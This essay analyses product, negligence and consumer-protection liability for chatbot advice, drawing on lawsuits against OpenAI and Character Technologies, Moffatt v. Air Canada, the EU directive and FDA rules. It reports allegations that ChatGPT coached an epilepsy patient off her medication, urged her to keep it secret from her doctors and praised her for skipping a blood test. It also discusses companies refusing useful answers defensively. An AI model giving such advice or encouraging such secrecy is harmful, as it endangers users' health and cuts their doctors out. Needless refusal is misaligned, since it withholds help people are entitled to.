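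OpenAI argues in 41 lawsuits over a school shooting in Canada that ChatGPT is a changing online service and that the First Amendment protects its conversations, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). The judge will hear arguments on 17 December on whether to move the cases to British Columbia.

Conway accepted that Character Technologies could rely on its users' right to receive speech, but said she was not prepared "at this stage" to hold that the chatbot's output was speech. The company had mostly asserted that a chatbot resembles books or video games, and she wanted it to explain how. *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, by the free-speech organisation FIRE, calls her analysis cursory. Another court could decide differently if it heard better arguments.

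### Immunity for other people's content

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects online services from liability as the publisher of content that someone else provided. Accounts differ on whether chatbot companies claim this protection. Moody's found that they generally had not, probably because their systems help to create the content. Frances, Pierre and Simpson (2026) describe it as a defence that companies have already used, in *The Psychiatrist's Preview of Legal Cases Against Big AI*. The National Law Review expects companies to try this defence and fail.

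Two rulings on social media show where the limit may lie. In *Patterson v. Meta*, a New York appeals court held that Section 230 protected platforms whose algorithms had allegedly recommended racist and violent posts to a man who later carried out a mass shooting. The court treated automated recommendation as a form of editing. In *North Carolina v. TikTok*, a state court let a claim proceed because it concerned deliberately addictive design rather than a publisher's traditional work.

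If other courts follow *Patterson*, a feed that ranks a stranger's post about stopping epilepsy drugs might have immunity, while a chatbot that writes the same advice probably would not. Both are advisory optimisers, and the user could suffer the same harm from either.

In March 2026, a Los Angeles jury awarded \$6 million to a claimant who said that Meta and Google had designed Instagram and YouTube to be addictive. Frances and colleagues report that jurors concluded the companies knew of the danger and failed to warn users. The claim succeeded even though the claimant had chosen to use the apps. But the case was about compulsive use rather than advice, and a jury's verdict does not bind other courts on what counts as a product.

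### How the user's decision affects the award

In most US states, a claimant's own carelessness reduces the award. This is *comparative fault*. If a jury values the loss at $D$ and assigns the claimant a share $f$ of the fault, a claimant in California receives

$$(1-f)D.$$

California applies this rule to defective products as well as to negligence. Since 2023, Florida has given nothing to most claimants who are more than half at fault, and in North Carolina almost any fault defeats the claim. For a loss of \$1 million, the awards would be:

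| Claimant's share of fault | California | Florida | North Carolina |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 | \$1,000,000 |
| 30% | \$700,000 | \$700,000 | nothing |
| 60% | \$400,000 | nothing | nothing |

Winters lives in Florida and sued in California, so the choice between the two states' laws could matter as much as what the jury thinks of his conduct.

Mint's *OpenAI faces lawsuit over GPT-4o's alleged role in woman's death* reports that Wan hid the plan from her doctors, declined a blood test that would have shown her falling drug levels, and voiced worries about the plan at least 158 times. OpenAI could point to these facts, which suggest that she knew she was taking a risk. But her parents allege that the chatbot recommended the secrecy, praised her for declining the test and told her not to worry. If they can prove this, it would be odd to count those decisions fully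 against her, because the advice helped to produce them. The system could also have sent her to a doctor each time she expressed a worry.

OpenAI has argued in court that the harm to Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, was due at least partly to his "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use" of ChatGPT, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. This argument is weaker for ordinary health questions. Under product law, manufacturers are generally expected to plan for foreseeable misuse. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports that OpenAI now says more than 300 million people a week ask ChatGPT about health and wellness. The company would struggle to argue that such questions were unexpected, but it could still claim not to have foreseen that someone would hide the answers from a neurologist.

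*Assumption of risk* is a stronger defence but needs more proof, because the claimant must have understood the particular danger and accepted it voluntarily. A user who knows that chatbots sometimes make mistakes does not necessarily know that this schedule could be fatal. California has merged most of this defence into comparative fault, so it usually only reduces an award there. It defeats the whole claim only in special settings such as sport, where people owe each other a more limited duty of care.

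### What a disclaimer can do

OpenAI publicly replied to Winters that ChatGPT is "not a doctor" and that nobody should use it as a substitute for medical care (IBTimes UK's *'God Is Still Holding Your Body Together'* quotes the statement in full). In its terms, OpenAI tells users not to treat the chatbot's output as their only source of truth, and the terms specifically mention medical decisions, according to Mediafax's *Un bărbat dă în judecată OpenAI*.

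A company can use a disclaimer as a waiver, in which the user gives up the right to sue. Courts are suspicious of waivers for essential services. In *Tunkl v. Regents* (1963), California's highest court refused to enforce a waiver that a hospital had made a patient sign before treating him. A disclaimer can also be a warning, and OpenAI's wording is closer to this. For a warning, courts ask whether it was clear, specific and visible when the user needed it.

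Winters's complaint focuses on the timing of the warnings. In October 2024, when he asked about numbness in his thigh, the chatbot told him to consult a healthcare provider. His lawyers allege that such reminders became rarer as his conversations grew longer and more personal. If so, he saw the warnings when he was asking fairly general questions and not when he was describing an emergency. A general sentence in the terms would also probably not outweigh a specific statement that his symptom was harmless. But a jury could think that he should have remembered the earlier reminders.

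OpenAI also uses a version of "not a doctor" in the Canadian shooting cases. It argues that it has no psychotherapist's duty to protect third parties because neither the company nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist, Infobae reports. *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* (Field, 2026) reports that Wan's parents base a claim on the missing licence, alleging that ChatGPT practised medicine without one. The two positions are compatible, since it is possible to act like a doctor without being one. But if a court decides that ChatGPT acted like a doctor, it would be harder to blame Wan for relying on it, because patients are ordinarily entitled to rely on medical advice.

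OpenAI has also said that the model Wan used is no longer available. It gave the same reply in May 2026 when the parents of Sam Nelson, who died of an overdose, sued over drug advice (Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*). It had removed GPT-4o from the consumer app on 13 February, a day before anyone found Wan's body. A product claim is about the version the injured person used, although the withdrawal may reassure current users. In California, claimants can use a later safety improvement as evidence that the earlier product was defective, but not to prove negligence. A withdrawal is weaker evidence, since a company may have other reasons for it.

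### Whether a customer has to check

*Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) answered this question for a much smaller loss. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about bereavement fares. It told him he could book at the normal price and apply for the reduction within 90 days. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and the airline refused to pay.

Air Canada argued that Moffatt could have found the right information by following the link. A tribunal in British Columbia disagreed, finding that he had no reason to know that one part of the company's website was accurate and another was not. It also found that the airline had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate. The airline also suggested that it wasn't liable for what the chatbot told customers, which the tribunal called a remarkable submission. The tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay C\$650.88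 in damages, plus interest and fees.

The decision supports users who rely on a company's own chatbot, but it comes from a small-claims tribunal and doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada was also the authority on its own fares, whereas OpenAI is not the authority on lamotrigine and tells users so. Wan's neurologist could have corrected the advice in one conversation, although the chatbot allegedly discouraged Wan from having it.

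### When a doctor stands between the system and the patient

Under the *learned-intermediary rule*, which most US states follow, the maker of a prescription drug meets its duty to warn patients by adequately warning the doctors who prescribe it. Courts assume that the doctor knows both the drug and the patient and will pass on what matters.

A company that sells a treatment-ranking tool to hospitals could make a similar argument. It would be most convincing if the company had told doctors about the tool's weaknesses, for example that its records don't show how ill the patients were. A company that left this out could not claim that the doctor was properly warned. The rule only covers warnings, so it would not protect a company from a claim that it designed the tool badly.

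The rule gives OpenAI little help with Wan or Winters, because no doctor saw the advice. In *Perez v. Wyeth* (1999), New Jersey's Supreme Court refused to let a drug company that had advertised directly to patients rely on the rule alone. Chatbots reach patients even more directly, because they answer each patient's own questions.

### Proving that the system was defective

Wan's parents do not have to find the faulty line in the training data. In California, a claimant can show either that a product was less safe than an ordinary user would expect or that its design caused the injury. If the claimant takes the second route, the company has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

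The parents' lawyers argue in the complaint that "Defendants knew how to build the guardrail Bowen needed". Their evidence consists mainly of comparisons. They point to the Model Spec, OpenAI's public rules for how its models should behave. It makes the limit on reproducing copyrighted text a firm rule that users cannot override, but gives the guidance on regulated medical advice a lower status.

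This shows that OpenAI could have written a stricter rule, but not that the model would have followed it. Medical advice is also harder to define than copied text. A ban on all prescription advice might have kept ChatGPT from warning Wan that stopping lamotrigine quickly is dangerous. A narrower rule against writing schedules for stopping seizure drugs would avoid this problem and be a better basis for the family's case.

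According to EURweb's *OpenAI Sued After Seattle Woman With Epilepsy Dies Following ChatGPT Medication Advice*, the family also says OpenAI reported in October 2025 that GPT-5 handled conversations about self-harm and emotional reliance more safely than its predecessor, GPT-4o. A safer design that already exists is good evidence that the company could have avoided a danger. But GPT-5 could be safer in those conversations without being safer when it gives advice about epilepsy drugs, so the family would need tests of that too.

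The family also has to prove causation, which is difficult because sudden unexpected death in epilepsy can happen to people who take their medicine. Wan's drug level after death was about a fifth of the lower end of the usual therapeutic range, which supports the claim but doesn't prove it. The family has one advantage over the doctors in the bromism case, who never saw their patient's conversation with ChatGPT. The New York Times reviewed more than 270,000 messages between Wan and the chatbot.

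Claimants may also be able to sue companies further up the supply chain. In *Garcia*, Judge Conway let a claim proceed against Google as the maker of a component, because Garcia alleged that Google had helped to build the underlying model into the app. This theory would be harder to use against a hospital that only sold records to a developer.

### The European Union's new rules

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, ends the dispute over whether software can be a product. It covers software explicitly, including AI systems, though not free and open-source software that developers supply outside a commercial activity. Several of its rules bear directly on the user's choice:

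- Companies cannot exclude this liability by contract, and a warning does not by itself make a defective product safe.
- A court may reduce or refuse compensation if the injured person's fault contributed to the damage.
- The company's liability to the injured person does not fall because a third party, such as a doctor, also contributed.

Claimants still have to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but courts can make this easier. If a claimant presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible, the court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. If the company does not, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court also presumes a defect or a causal link if technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or the link is likely. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

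Suppose a tool recommends a harmful treatment because its training data omitted how ill patients were. If a court ordered disclosure, the injured patient's expert could examine which variables the developers recorded and how many similar patients received the treatment. The company might reply that no one could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which is a defence in most member states. This defence would be harder to argue for confounding than for a newly discovered fault in a measuring device.

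The directive covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to property or data. It does not cover purely financial losses or discrimination, so a client who lost savings through an automated adviser would need another legal basis. New York law has a similar limit. Mondaq reports that in December 2025 a federal court dismissed the claims in *De Leon v. DraftKings*, a case about gambling addiction, because product liability in New York requires physical injury.

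The directive's preamble also excludes information from the definition of a product. A newspaper column told readers to leave grated horseradish on their skin for two to five hours instead of two to five minutes, and one reader had a toxic reaction. In 2021 the EU's Court of Justice held that the wrong advice did not make the newspaper a defective product. A chatbot company will probably argue that its chatbot's answers are information too, and claimants will reply that the software produced them. European courts could therefore face the same argument as American ones, despite the directive's clearer definition.

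Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put the directive into national law. Germany's cabinet approved a bill in December 2025. If a state misses the deadline, claimants generally can't enforce the directive itself against a private company, although courts must interpret existing national law in line with it as far as possible. The new rules apply only to products that reach the market after the deadline, so they would not have helped a European user of GPT-4o in Wan's position.

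### When a human decision counts as real

Other laws can apply before anyone is hurt, depending on whether a person really made the decision. The EU's data-protection law gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated processing. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, argued that it only produced scores and that banks made the decisions. In December 2023 the Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In that case, a low score led to refusal almost every time, so the bank's formal decision made little difference.

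The court looked at how the bank used the score, not at who had the authority to decide. A hospital could use the same test to check whether doctors judge a system's advice for themselves, by measuring how often they depart from it and whether they do so when it is wrong. The test is harder to apply to patients, because the law protects people from decisions that others make about them. A patient who picks a drug from a ranked list makes the decision themselves, even if the list leaves them little real choice.

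Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people who oversee them can understand their limits, remain aware of automation bias and override the output. An amending law that took effect in July 2026 postponed these requirements to 2 December 2027 for listed high-risk uses, such as credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other safety laws already regulate. Ben Green's findings about human oversight are a reason to test whether such designs work.

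Article 14 also gives little help to people who use a chatbot at home. The Act's duties for organisations that use AI don't apply to personal use, and a general chatbot doesn't become high-risk just because someone asks it about their medicine.

In the United States, some decision-support software is exempt from regulation as a medical device if it advises health professionals and lets them independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that they need not rely primarily on the software. Guidance from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) in 2022 allowed this exemption for software that offered a list of options but not for software that gave one specific recommendation. In its January 2026 revision, the FDA says it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets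 the other conditions.

The change makes sense, because a longer list of options does not give a doctor more protection if every option rests on the same bad records. Being able to review the basis for a recommendation is more useful, though a doctor may still be unable to tell from a summary of the evidence that a measurement was biased.

The exemption does not cover software that advises patients, so US law doesn't assume that patients can check treatment advice as a professional can. Whether patient-facing software counts as a device depends largely on its intended use. OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT Health does not replace professional care may therefore help keep it outside the device rules, whether or not users read the statement.

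### Whether liability would take away useful advice

Companies and free-speech advocates warn that broad liability would harm people who benefit from chatbots. Character Technologies' lawyers argued that lawsuits like Garcia's could have a "chilling effect" on the industry, according to LegalReader. *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the company's argument that courts have consistently dismissed similar claims over harmful speech and that changing the chatbot would infringe its users' right to receive speech. Replying to Winters, OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri said AI can help people find clearer answers and prepare for conversations with health professionals.

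There is a good economic reason to worry about defensive refusals. Suppose an answer is worth \$5 to the user, earns the company \$0.05, and has a one-in-10-million chance of causing a \$1 million loss. The expected loss is \$0.10, so the answer is well worth giving. But a company that had to pay for every injury would lose \$0.05 on average per answer, and would do better to refuse.

Without liability, the company has the opposite problem, because it also earns \$0.05 from an answer that has a one-in-1,000 chance of causing the same loss, although the expected harm is \$1,000. Benjamin Schenck, one of the Wan family's lawyers, told KIRO 7 that they want to "create a cost" for people who don't prioritise consumer safety in product design, EURweb reports. Frances and colleagues argue that lawsuits are the only realistic check on AI companies, because they expect lobbying to prevent proper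 regulation.

A rule that makes companies pay only for harm that reasonable precautions would have prevented works in both examples. In the first, a careful company owes nothing for the rare injury and can keep answering. In the second, refusing to answer is the reasonable precaution. Courts will sometimes misjudge what was reasonable, so companies might still refuse too often. But neither negligence nor a defect test that weighs risks against benefits makes them liable for every wrong answer. The industry's argument is therefore much stronger against liability for all bad advice than against the claims in Wan's case, which concern a specific and dangerous kind of help.

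State governments have brought cases that depend less on what any user did. On 14 October 2026, eight states, including Arizona and Iowa, sued OpenAI separately under consumer-protection laws, alleging that it had promoted ChatGPT as safe without adequately disclosing risks that include dangerous medical advice. They want civil penalties and orders against misleading safety claims, according to Mint's *Did Sam Altman put profits before safety?*, and OpenAI replied that no system is perfect and that it would keep improving its safeguards. A New Mexico jury had already imposed a \$375 million penalty on Meta under that state's consumer-protection law. Such cases depend mainly on what the company told the public, so a user's failure to check the advice is a much weaker defence. They could also make marketing more honest without making the company refuse any questions, but the penalties would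 not compensate Winters or Wan's parents.
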